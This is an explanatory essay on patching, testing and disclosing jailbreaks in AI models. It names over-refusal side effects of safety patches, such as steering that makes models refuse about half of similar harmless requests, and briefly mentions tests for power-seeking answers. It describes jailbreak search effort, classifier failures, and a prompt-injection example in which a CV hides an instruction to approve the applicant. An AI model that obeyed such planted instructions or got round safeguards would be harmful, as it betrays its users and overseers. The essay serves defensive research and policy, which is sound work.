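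The system also has an equivalent of software's regression tests, which check that a change has not broken something that used to work. A new filter is deployed only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Because each version is compared only with the one before it, small losses could still add up over many updates. That did not happen over the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe in detail. Scores on the earlier threats stayed above 93, and scores on five of six general safety tests ended slightly higher than they began.

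Some of these updates made the filter less restrictive. For one new style of request, the original filter had blocked 67% of harmless messages and nearly all harmful ones. After the update, it blocked 1.7% of harmless messages and still blocked 98% of harmful ones. Developers can therefore patch over-refusal too, provided they collect harmless examples as carefully as harmful ones.

These are the vendor's own figures, and they cover only the time after staff confirm a threat. Nobody knows how long attackers had been using each one before then. Detection can also fail altogether. When Ming and colleagues tried AdaptiveGuard on their six threats, it never reacted to two, because the harmful messages looked like ordinary text.

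### Damage close to the repair

A patch can damage how a model handles requests that resemble the one it was meant to block, and a general safety test can miss this. In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) tested for this damage. They collected 400 prompts that had drawn usable harmful answers from eight open-weight models, 50 for each model. (Shen and colleagues built an unrelated benchmark of the same name for software patches.)

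For each prompt, another AI model wrote 19 harmful variants, such as paraphrases and translations, and ten similar but harmless prompts. Five of the harmless prompts kept the structure of the original request but asked for something innocent, and the other five used its alarming words in a harmless question. A well-patched model should refuse the harmful variants and still answer the harmless prompts.

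Canesse and colleagues tested four methods of activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model while it is producing an answer, without retraining it. A method called AST pushes the model towards refusal on every prompt. The other three try to push only when a prompt seems harmful. The averages over four models were:

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless neighbours answered |
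|---|---|---|
| No patch | 30.4% | 98.4% |
| CAST | 72.5% | 80.3% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.8% | 89.7% |
| AdaSteer | 85.3% | 83.1% |
| AST | 90.2% | 51.5% |

No method came close to making the models refuse the harmful prompts without also making them refuse similar harmless ones. AST worked best on the harmful prompts, but it left the models refusing almost half of the similar harmless prompts. AlphaSteer did the least damage, but it still raised refusals of those harmless prompts from about 2% to 10% and failed to block a fifth of the harmful ones.

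A standard test of general knowledge would have missed some of this damage. CAST lowered one Llama model's score on the test by only 0.07 percentage points, but it reduced the share of harmless neighbours that the model answered from 97.1% to 70.8%.

Ordinary users would be affected much less than the table suggests, because few of them ask questions that closely resemble requests for a weapon. Those who do may be chemists, nurses or security staff with good reasons for asking. The study also covers only steering, mostly on small models, so further tests are needed before applying its results to filters or retraining. Sangfor's experience suggests that a filter can do considerably better if it is trained on carefully chosen harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

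Software patches cause side effects too, but programmers can often work out which other parts of a program depend on the lines they changed. Retraining can alter any of a model's behaviours. Because there is no limit to the number of behaviours, a developer can check only some of them and may leave out one that matters, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

### What patching every day would achieve

If developers repaired jailbreaks fast enough, an attacker might never get much use out of one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to argue that a hypothetical developer's model is safe enough to release. The developer collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, and buys others on black markets. It adds them to the training data and updates the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. That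 figure is an assumption, so it isn't evidence of how fast real companies repair jailbreaks.

Their model counts the time that safeguards cost an attacker. Suppose a project needs answers to r harmful requests, and the attacker can make use of Q answers a day. If E(r) is the extra time spent getting round the safeguards, the project takes

r/Q + E(r)

Rapid patching increases E(r). Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers, can use three a day and takes five days to find each jailbreak. The figure of three a day comes from an example by Clymer and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. If nobody patches the jailbreak, the project takes 25 days. If the developer removes each jailbreak after one day's use, the attacker needs 20 of them and the project takes 120 days. If a small change immediately revives half of the patched jailbreaks, the project takes about 73 days. A patch that blocks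 close variants therefore delays the attacker much more than one that blocks a single wording.

Clymer and colleagues propose testing directly whether a model can be patched. When a tester finds a jailbreak, the developer would make several variations of it, give each to a different tester and see how well the patching works.

They also give the developer a month to respond, for example by restricting access to the model, if its safeguards fail badly. In a simulation with example numbers, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was quick enough. This result depends on attackers needing weeks or months of help. If a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within a few days, the developer would respond too late. Peng and colleagues make the same point about cases where one harmful answer is enough.

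Anthropic moved more slowly with Fable 5 than the imaginary developer did. Nineteen days passed between the model's suspension and its return with a new classifier, though the government's order may account for part of the delay. Nobody could use the jailbreak during that time because the model was unavailable to everyone.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that has released a model's weights can't do any of this for the copies already downloaded. It can publish an improved version, but the old one remains available, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters.

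Software vendors, like developers of open-weight models, can't recall old copies, and many customers are slow to patch. But those customers are the likely victims of an attack, so they have a reason to install the patch. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to install a patch against misuse, and may be the person it is meant to stop, so we should expect these patches to work less well than software patches.

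The comparison with software patching fits better where the flaw harms the model's operator. A company whose customer-service assistant leaks private data wants a corrected version as much as any Windows user wants a security update. Open weights are an advantage in such cases because the company can repair the model itself without waiting for the developer, much as researchers modify models themselves when they experiment with steering.

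### Proofs that some flaws remain

Some researchers have tried to prove that no amount of training or filtering can make a model completely safe. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023), the best-known result on training, treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training can make the bad part very unlikely, but if its probability stays above zero, a long enough prompt can make it dominate.

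A simplified version of the mathematics shows how. Let α be the initial probability of the bad part. Suppose each sentence of the prompt is more typical of the bad part than of the good one, and so multiplies the odds in its favour by exp(β). After n sentences, the odds are

α/(1 − α) × exp(βn)

If α is one in a million and β is 1, an attacker needs 19 sentences to make the bad part 99% likely. If further training makes α a million times smaller, the attacker needs 33, only 14 more, because the necessary length grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

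The theorem assumes that the model weighs evidence in roughly this way, that the two parts remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and that the user can write as much as necessary. It proves that a suitable prompt exists, but not that anyone can find it easily. It also doesn't cover safeguards outside the model. A hosted service can limit the length of prompts, block answers with a classifier and close accounts. The theorem is therefore a good reason not to rely on training alone, and it matters most for open-weight models, whose users can remove every other safeguard.

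In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no efficient filter can tell all harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof relies on standard assumptions from cryptography, including that some problems take a known amount of computing to solve. If the model has enough computing power to work out what a prompt means and the filter doesn't, harmful and harmless prompts can look the same to the filter. They also describe a setting in which filtering the model's answers is just as intractable.

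This matters in practice because developers want filters to use much less computation than the models they protect. But the proof shows only that such models can exist, and an attacker needs the model to do the extra work and still give a useful answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that disguised requests and answers. On a set of difficult science questions, the model's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. They warn that attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

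A filter can also read the numbers that the model computes as it answers, so it doesn't have to interpret the text from scratch. The first stage of Anthropic's final system works this way. For a mid-sized open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a check needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each word or piece of a word, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The proof about external filters does not directly cover this design. At present, ordinary errors in training and filtering seem a more pressing problem than either theorem.

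### Looking for the equivalent of a memory-safe language

Google reduced memory-safety flaws in Android by writing new code in languages that prevent them. SQL injection, another old type of software flaw, also has a structural fix. Websites use the language SQL to send commands to their databases. If a site pastes a visitor's text into a command, the visitor can add instructions of their own to read or change other people's records. A *parameterised query* prevents this by keeping the visitor's text separate from the command, so the database never runs the text as a command.

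Language models have a similar problem, called prompt injection. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to assess a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve the application. The model may follow that instruction. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the similarity is misleading. He points out that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next piece of text from everything before it. Developers can make an attack less likely by marking some text as data or training the model to give it less weight, but this doesn't rule it out. He thinks there may never be a complete fix inside the model.

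He advises limiting what the system around the model can do. For example, he recommends that a model have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading, for as long as it is reading it. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then lose access to its owner's files, since the stranger has no right to them.

David C also cites a more elaborate design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. In outline, one model sees only the user's request and plans the steps. Another reads the untrusted text but can't take actions. An ordinary program carries out the plan and checks where each piece of data may go. If somebody hides an instruction in an email, the model that reads the email can't carry it out.

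This design is the closest equivalent to a memory-safe language, because the ordinary program enforces its rules whatever the email contains. Like Rust, it rules out only certain mistakes. An email can still mislead the model that summarises it. The design also makes some useful tasks difficult, such as doing whatever a colleague's message requests.

Even a complete fix can take a long time to spread. Researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built without protection. David C fears that companies are now repeating this mistake by adding language models to most of their products.

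Separating instructions from data does not help when the harmful request comes from the user. The closest thing to a structural fix is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, so that a jailbreak cannot extract it. Developers can remove it from the training data or try to erase it after training. Clymer and colleagues consider removal from the training data unproven, partly because the same knowledge often has legitimate uses, and report that researchers have circumvented existing erasure methods. Either approach, if made reliable, would be especially valuable for open-weight models, because every copy would have the protection from the start.

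## How hard it is to find a flaw in a deployed model

No developer has a design that rules out jailbreaks, so it matters a lot how long people take to find them. A casual user can find a jailbreak that takes ten minutes, but not one that takes a team of experts a month.

### Searching while the provider watches

People can search a copy of Windows for flaws in private, but every attempt to find a flaw in a hosted model passes through the provider's servers. The provider can store these attempts, see which ones set off its classifiers, and close the user's account.

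Searching for a flaw takes many attempts, which the provider can see. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that testers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final classifier system and made about 198,000 attempts, or roughly 114 an hour. The only high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at that pace. Since the system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a typical user who sent 3,400 queries would get about two refusals on average. If even a tenth of the attacker's attempts set off the classifiers, the attacker would get 340. A provider could easily tell these two accounts apart. It would have more trouble with a chemist whose work often sets off the classifiers, or with an attacker who spreads the attempts over dozens of accounts.

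Clymer and colleagues suggest a way to include bans in an estimate of an attacker's effort. Testers keep their accounts during the main test, but the developer tells them each time it would have banned them and adds time to their score. A different team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, which determines how much time to add per ban. As an invented example, if testers take 30 hours to find a jailbreak and would have been banned 20 times, and each new account takes two hours to get, an attacker would need 70 hours.

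The provider can also withdraw the model that researchers are testing. On the evening Anthropic suspended Fable 5, Willison (2026) was running a script that queried the model about once a minute. The script got a reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and an error a minute later.

Attackers can avoid some of this scrutiny by practising privately on an open-weight model, because some jailbreaks that work on one model also work on others. But the open-weight model lacks the hosted model's classifiers, so attackers still have to test against those where the provider can see the attempts.

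Attackers also need to know when they have succeeded. When a program crashes, someone fuzzing it knows they have found a flaw. A novice who gets instructions for a chemical weapon can't tell whether they are correct without following them. This difficulty offers less protection against cyberattacks, since an attacker can run the code that a model writes and see whether it works.

### What a clean test rules out

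If each query has a chance p of producing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100,000 tests, that chance is 5% when p is about 3 in 100,000. A developer who sees no failures in 100,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100,000. A model with that rate would still fail about 30,000 times in a billion queries.

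| Failure rate per query | Chance of at least one failure in 100,000 tests | Expected failures in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.995% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01% | 1 |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A model that passes a test of 1,000 queries without a failure could still fail as often as about 3 times in 1,000.

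Rare failures are hard to find by running more tests. A developer would need about 30 million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 10 million queries. The developer might be able to afford the tests, but a person or program would also have to judge 30 million answers. If an automated judge wrongly marked one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, the developer would have to pick out, on average, only three real failures from about 3,000 false alarms.

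The calculation also assumes that the test queries resemble those users will send. This assumption is reasonable for accidental failures if the developer samples from past traffic, but not for attacks.

An average failure rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across queries. A rate of 1 in 10 million could mean that every query has the same small chance of failing, or that one query in 10 million fails every time, which would be much more useful to an attacker.

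### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Ordinary tests record only whether the model failed. Jones and colleagues try to learn more from a small test by measuring how likely the model was to fail on each query, which they call the query's *elicitation probability*. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful sentence without waiting for the model to produce it. A model may refuse two queries in every test but have a one in a thousand chance of failing on one and a one in a trillion chance of failing on the other.

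Most of the risk often comes from the worst queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also apply to floods, to argue that for large n

log(−log Q(n)) = c − k·log n

where c and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten worst queries in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n.

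Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst query in 100 has a 10⁻⁸ probability of causing a failure and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Under the formula, it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 4.5 for the worst in 10,000 and about 3.4 for the worst in 100,000, which is a probability of about one in 2,400. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably have seen no failures, yet could predict that someone who repeated the worst of 100,000 queries a few thousand times would probably cause one.

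To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, that figure was 72%.

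The forecasts' average error across all sample sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that figure and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Many of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error was always below two percentage points. It is better for a safety test to err on the high side, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve.

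The method also worked for behaviour that involves no attacker. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 90,000 sets of standing instructions and tested whether any would lead it to choose, for example, a power-seeking answer to a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by five percentage points on average. Tests like this might give warning of tendencies that appear only in ordinary use, provided that developers have already thought of them.

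These results are still far from a forecast for a real release. The deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, but a deployment with a billion queries is a million times the size of a test with 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend further, but they have not tested this. The simulated attackers also did not learn from their failures, and the study leaves open what happens when attackers adapt.

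### Paying strangers to try

A bounty measures the work of people who adapt their attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran on a prototype of its classifiers. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Participants had to get a model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

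No participant found a way to get all ten questions answered with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Of the 113 reports they submitted, nine got answers to more than six questions at that level. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, but the estimate relies partly on self-reported hours.

Anthropic could not have sold the prototype, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a more practical version to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. For five days nobody got it to answer all eight questions. Four people did so in the last two days, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a jailbreak that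 Anthropic considered borderline universal.

The late burst of successes looks a little like the honeymoon effect in software, but the cash prizes Anthropic announced on the third day may also explain it. Anthropic paid $55,000 to the four people who succeeded.

The two results alone don't show whether the prototype was safer. Finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one every 1,600 hours. At that rate, participants in the public demonstration would have found about two in their 3,700 hours, so the one they did find is unsurprising even if the two systems were equally hard to break.

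Bounties also make some things easier for testers than they would be for criminals. Anthropic told participants in the first bounty which of their answers had passed, and an automated grader gave those in the demonstration faster feedback. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the week and did not use the monitoring that it says it could apply to real users. But criminals have no deadline and may expect to earn more than $15,000.

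Sharma and colleagues also found that many of the highest-scoring reports earned their scores by exploiting the grading rules more than any weakness in the safeguards. One report that looked like a universal jailbreak had benefited from an ordinary programming mistake, which let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. A language model's safeguards can therefore fail because of bugs in the conventional software they depend on.

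The time a successful tester spent can understate how hard a flaw is to find. The high-risk attack on Anthropic's final system took one tester 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours and found only that one. An attacker should probably expect to need closer to 1,736 hours, unless they are as good as the tester who succeeded. Testers of the older design found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer every question with at least half the usual detail, after an average of 27 hours each. They found only one against the single classifier that replaced it, after 100 hours.

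### What specialists can do in a day

The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its staff have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested. For questions about biological misuse, the time an expert needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading systems released six months apart.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents this as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations, but it compares only two systems. The earlier one took ten minutes to break because an already public attack worked, whereas the later one required a new attack. The comparison therefore shows that one developer had blocked the known attacks, which is real progress but doesn't establish a trend.

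Other measurements by the same team show uneven progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. He calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". One difficulty is that the testers keep improving, so seven hours of their work in 2025 may have achieved more than seven hours a year earlier.

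The newest results suggest that these experts still typically need hours rather than weeks to find a flaw. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 after tests that included red teaming for cyberattacks and trials by nearly 200 early-access partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI developed a jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

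GPT-5.6 seems to have been no harder to jailbreak. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks apparently did not make the model any worse at hacking tasks. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks it knew about, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

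| System | Subject | Searchers | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic prototype | Several weapon types | 183 bounty hunters | 4,720 hours | 0 |
| Anthropic public demonstration | Chemical weapons | 339 volunteers | 3,700 hours | 1, and 1 borderline |
| Anthropic final system | Several weapon types | Bounty hunters | 1,736 hours | 0 |
| Earlier system in AISI's comparison | Biological misuse | AISI experts | 10 minutes | 1 |
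| Later system in AISI's comparison | Biological misuse | AISI experts | Over 7 hours | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | AISI experts | 6 hours | 1 |

Skill probably explains some of the gap in the table between AISI's experts and the bounty hunters. For Anthropic's two-stage system, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks that the bounty hunters had missed. But the table doesn't prove that AISI's experts are hundreds of times faster, because the systems, subjects and definitions of success all differ, and AISI's staff have spent years accumulating attacks and tools that a newcomer would have to develop.

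A developer can truthfully report thousands of hours of testing without a universal jailbreak even if a specialist could break the system in a day. The number of hours is therefore weak evidence of how hard the system is to break unless the developer also describes who did the testing.

### Whether ordinary language makes it easier

Finding a buffer overflow requires some knowledge of programming, but anyone who can write a sentence can try to jailbreak a model. Simple jailbreaks therefore require less skill. AISI found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, and that some answered certain malicious requests without one.

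In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from publicly known techniques. They sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first unchanged and then rewritten with these techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7%. For the three smaller models, it rose by about 21 percentage points, so the five larger models must have been about as safe on average with the attacks as without them.

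This might mean the larger models resist well-known attacks, but Maple and colleagues warn of other explanations. A model may fail to interpret a rewritten prompt, or it may refuse because the prompt looks like a jailbreak. They also found that their automated judges tended to mark safe answers as unsafe. Each attack was a single message to a model without external safeguards, so the results are weak evidence of how a hosted service would withstand a persistent attacker.

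Universal jailbreaks of well-defended systems are harder to find. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than the seven hours its experts took, and only one of the 339 people in Anthropic's demonstration found a clearly universal one. Being able to write attacks in ordinary language lets far more people look for these jailbreaks, but it doesn't seem to make them much more likely to find one.

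Using a universal jailbreak can still take very little skill. Clymer and colleagues' definition covers only procedures that are automatic or trivial for a person to carry out. If an expert publishes or sells one, its users need none of the expert's skill. Software exploits, such as the one for the Windows cursor flaw, spread in the same way. A provider that sees the queries has a better chance of noticing and blocking the spread.

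More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In a public competition that AISI helped to run, a model's score on difficult science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. AISI attributes most of the difference to how much work companies put into their defences.

### Before and after release

Far more people can search for flaws in a model after its release. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 had spent an hour a week trying to jailbreak it, that would have been 5,000 hours a week, more than the total hours spent on Anthropic's first bounty. The one in 100,000 is a made-up figure, and most of those people would be amateurs trying the same few tricks. Still, premise 2, that search effort after release far exceeds the vendor's, seems more likely to be true of a popular chatbot than of OpenSSL.

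Even a good test result rules out little when users put in that much effort. The testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours, but that result is compatible with a rate of one every 580 hours. If the 5,000 weekly hours were as productive as the testers', users could find up to eight or nine universal jailbreaks a week without contradicting the test. The true number is probably much lower, but the test can't show that.

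Researchers can rarely check pre-release estimates of how hard it is to find a flaw against what people find after release. Evaluators sometimes publish how long their first jailbreak took, but developers seldom publish how many jailbreaks outsiders found later or how long they searched. Developers also change their safeguards in response to the tests, so the released system differs somewhat from the one the evaluators broke.

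Red teamers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release without finding a universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers then found a bypass within three days, which contradicts the earlier result only if the bypass was universal. Comparing the two searches properly would require knowing how many hours Amazon's researchers spent and how many kinds of harmful request their technique unlocked.

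Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep testing after release, so that the developer can see whether the effort needed to find a flaw is falling. Jones and colleagues suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic as well. Only the provider of a hosted model could do this, by tracking the highest elicitation probability among its users' queries and estimating how much longer the model can run before a failure becomes likely.

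## Reporting and disclosure of flaws in AI models

Searching for flaws after release makes a product safer only if the people who find them tell the developer and the developer fixes them. Software vendors and outside researchers argued for years about how this should work before settling on a system. AI developers have adopted parts of it, mostly for flaws that resemble ordinary security flaws.

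### How reports reach a software vendor

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor about a flaw privately, and both keep it secret while the vendor prepares a patch. They publish the details when this period of secrecy, called an embargo, ends. A deadline keeps the vendor from putting off the fix forever. *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) describes large open-source projects where the deadline is 90 days.

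Some software flaws affect several vendors, so a coordinator may have to contact them all. CERT/CC, a US centre, has accepted reports, arranged fixes and published advisories since 1988 (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*). A CVE number gives everyone the same name for a flaw, so customers can check whether a patch covers it. Bounties give finders a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it to an attacker.

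### When reporting a flaw reduces harm

Rescorla asked whether a finder should report a flaw at all. Reporting it leads to public attacks once the patch is out, at a cost of C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, it costs nothing. But there is a probability p that a criminal finds it, and the cost is then C_pub plus C_priv, the cost of the secret attacks that come first. Reporting therefore lowers the expected cost of break-ins only if

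p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

This is the same as requiring C_priv to be more than (1 − p)/p times C_pub. If p is 8%, secret exploitation has to cost more than 11.5 times (0.92/0.08) as much as public exploitation.

| Chance that a criminal finds the flaw | C_priv must be more than |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99 × C_pub |
| 8% | 11.5 × C_pub |
| 20% | 4 × C_pub |
| 50% | 1 × C_pub |
| 90% | 0.11 × C_pub |

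The rediscovery rates given earlier, from about 6% to 22%, would put the multiple between roughly 16 and 4. These rates are only a rough guide to p. They cover limited periods rather than the flaw's whole life, which tends to make them too low, but they also include rediscovery by people who would report the flaw, which tends to make them too high.

Rescorla thought the condition was hard to meet. If the supply of flaws is practically endless, p is close to zero and reporting nearly always does harm. If people eventually find every flaw, p is 1 and the condition holds, but reporting also makes the public attacks happen sooner. Most people would rather suffer a given loss later than now. He calculated that, at a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by a criminal would have to cause about 12% more losses than discovery by a researcher to justify reporting. At 12% a year, it would have to cause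 about 52% more.

Rescorla's condition treats each flaw separately, so it leaves out some benefits of reporting. A vendor can search for similar flaws, as Microsoft did, and teach its programmers to avoid the mistake. Reports may also embarrass vendors into writing safer software, though he knew of no good data on this.

AI tools are now changing both sides of the calculation for ordinary software. Stanley, quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in the same email thread, was "sorely tempted" to assume that anyone could easily find a flaw that a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop keeping such flaws secret. Coopersmith added that maintainers of the Linux kernel and of widely used internet name servers seemed to agree. If they are right, p has risen a lot, which favours reporting and makes long embargoes less useful.

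C_pub has probably risen too. Saini's *AI Openness* describes companies that collect AI-discovered flaws privately and give fixes to paying subscribers or approved members before the public. The companies justify this by saying that attackers can turn a published patch into a working exploit within hours. They have a commercial interest in saying so, but the concern is old. Rescorla mentioned persistent rumours that attackers studied patches to find the flaws being fixed.

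The rise in p could easily matter more than the rise in C_pub. If p rises from 8% to 50% while C_pub triples, C_priv has to be more than three times the old C_pub for the condition to hold, compared with 11.5 times before. Aspen Digital calls the practice of finding, disclosing and patching flaws one after another over weeks and months "fundamentally broken". The condition supports patching much faster, because quick patching lowers C_pub, but it doesn't support giving up on reporting.

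### Hosted and open-weight models

C_pub should be much lower for a hosted model, because the developer can fix the model centrally without announcing what was wrong. Attackers never receive a copy of the patch, so they can't reverse-engineer it. They can only send the model more requests and see what has changed.

Suppose p is 8% and secret exploitation would cost $1 million. For a program with a C_pub of $10 million, reporting costs $10 million and silence costs an average of $880,000. For a hosted model with a C_pub of $50,000, reporting costs $50,000, which is less than the $84,000 average cost of silence. These amounts are invented, but they show that central repair can make reporting cheaper than silence even if the flaw is no more likely to be rediscovered.

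This argument holds only if the repair blocks more than one wording of the jailbreak. Rescorla's condition also leaves out the drawbacks of patching, such as extra refusals of harmless requests. Because patches for machine learning are often partial and have significant drawbacks, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends in an older brief that disclosures emphasise ways to limit the damage.

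For an open-weight model, C_pub doesn't shrink in this way, because old copies stay unrepaired. A published jailbreak might still add little harm, since anyone who runs a copy can already leave out its filters. Reporting such a jailbreak mainly helps the developer make the next version safer.

If a flaw harms whoever runs the model, the risks and benefits of publishing it are closer to those for a software flaw. Publication then puts companies at greater risk only until they install a corrected version.

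### What vendors' policies cover

Piao and colleagues studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, with data up to August 2025. They found that 40% paid bounties, 16% had a formal policy without payment and 8% offered only a contact address. The other 36% had no public channel for reports. Only 18% of the companies mentioned AI flaws explicitly.

The best-known chatbots are somewhat better covered than these figures suggest. Among companies that provide the underlying models, 48% mentioned AI flaws in their policies and only 8% had no channel for reporting flaws. Channels were most often missing among sellers of data science platforms, which outsiders may find harder to attack. A company may accept reports of flaws that its policy doesn't mention. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has patched a prompt injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI.

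Vendors are least willing to accept reports about harmful content. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents that Piao and colleagues linked to these vendors, but only 5% of the vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage, so it probably overstates how common these incidents are compared with security failures that get less coverage.

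Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing them completely may be infeasible. The first is a good reason if the only possible victims are other users of the product, but not if somebody uses the model's answer to attack other people. OpenAI argued that model security issues are unsuitable for bounties because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". But Peng and colleagues' results suggest that a developer can often block most attacks of a known type.

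Vendors that accept reports of AI flaws don't appear to consider them trivial, judging by what they pay. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

### Reporting a jailbreak

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete way to report a jailbreak, according to Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave. Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They know the process well, but they also stand to benefit from better terms for testers.

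Both companies run bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades their work by criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms prohibit participants from revealing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. This restriction has no end date, whereas a software embargo usually ends after a few months.

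Developers have good reason to keep jailbreak prompts and the model's answers secret, because the answers may be dangerous and a small change to a prompt may revive a blocked attack. They have less reason to hide that somebody found a universal jailbreak or how long it took to fix. Without these facts, outsiders can't tell whether developers are fixing jailbreaks as fast as people find them.

Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 works more like the disclosure of software vulnerabilities. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open with this programme because the US government's action over Fable 5 had put pressure on it.

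Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. SpaceXAI directs people to an email address instead. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have acted on the report without telling him, but a researcher who hears nothing more can't know when it is safe to publish.

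Researchers may also worry about legal action. Some vendors offer a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 18% of those that did not. A safe harbour may not protect someone who tests for jailbreaks, because many policies exclude jailbreaks and trying to obtain harmful answers breaks the developers' usage rules.

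Developers might have legal reasons to ignore reports too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a company's own record of a danger could later help people who sue it for negligence. They have no direct evidence that this is why any particular developer didn't respond to a report.

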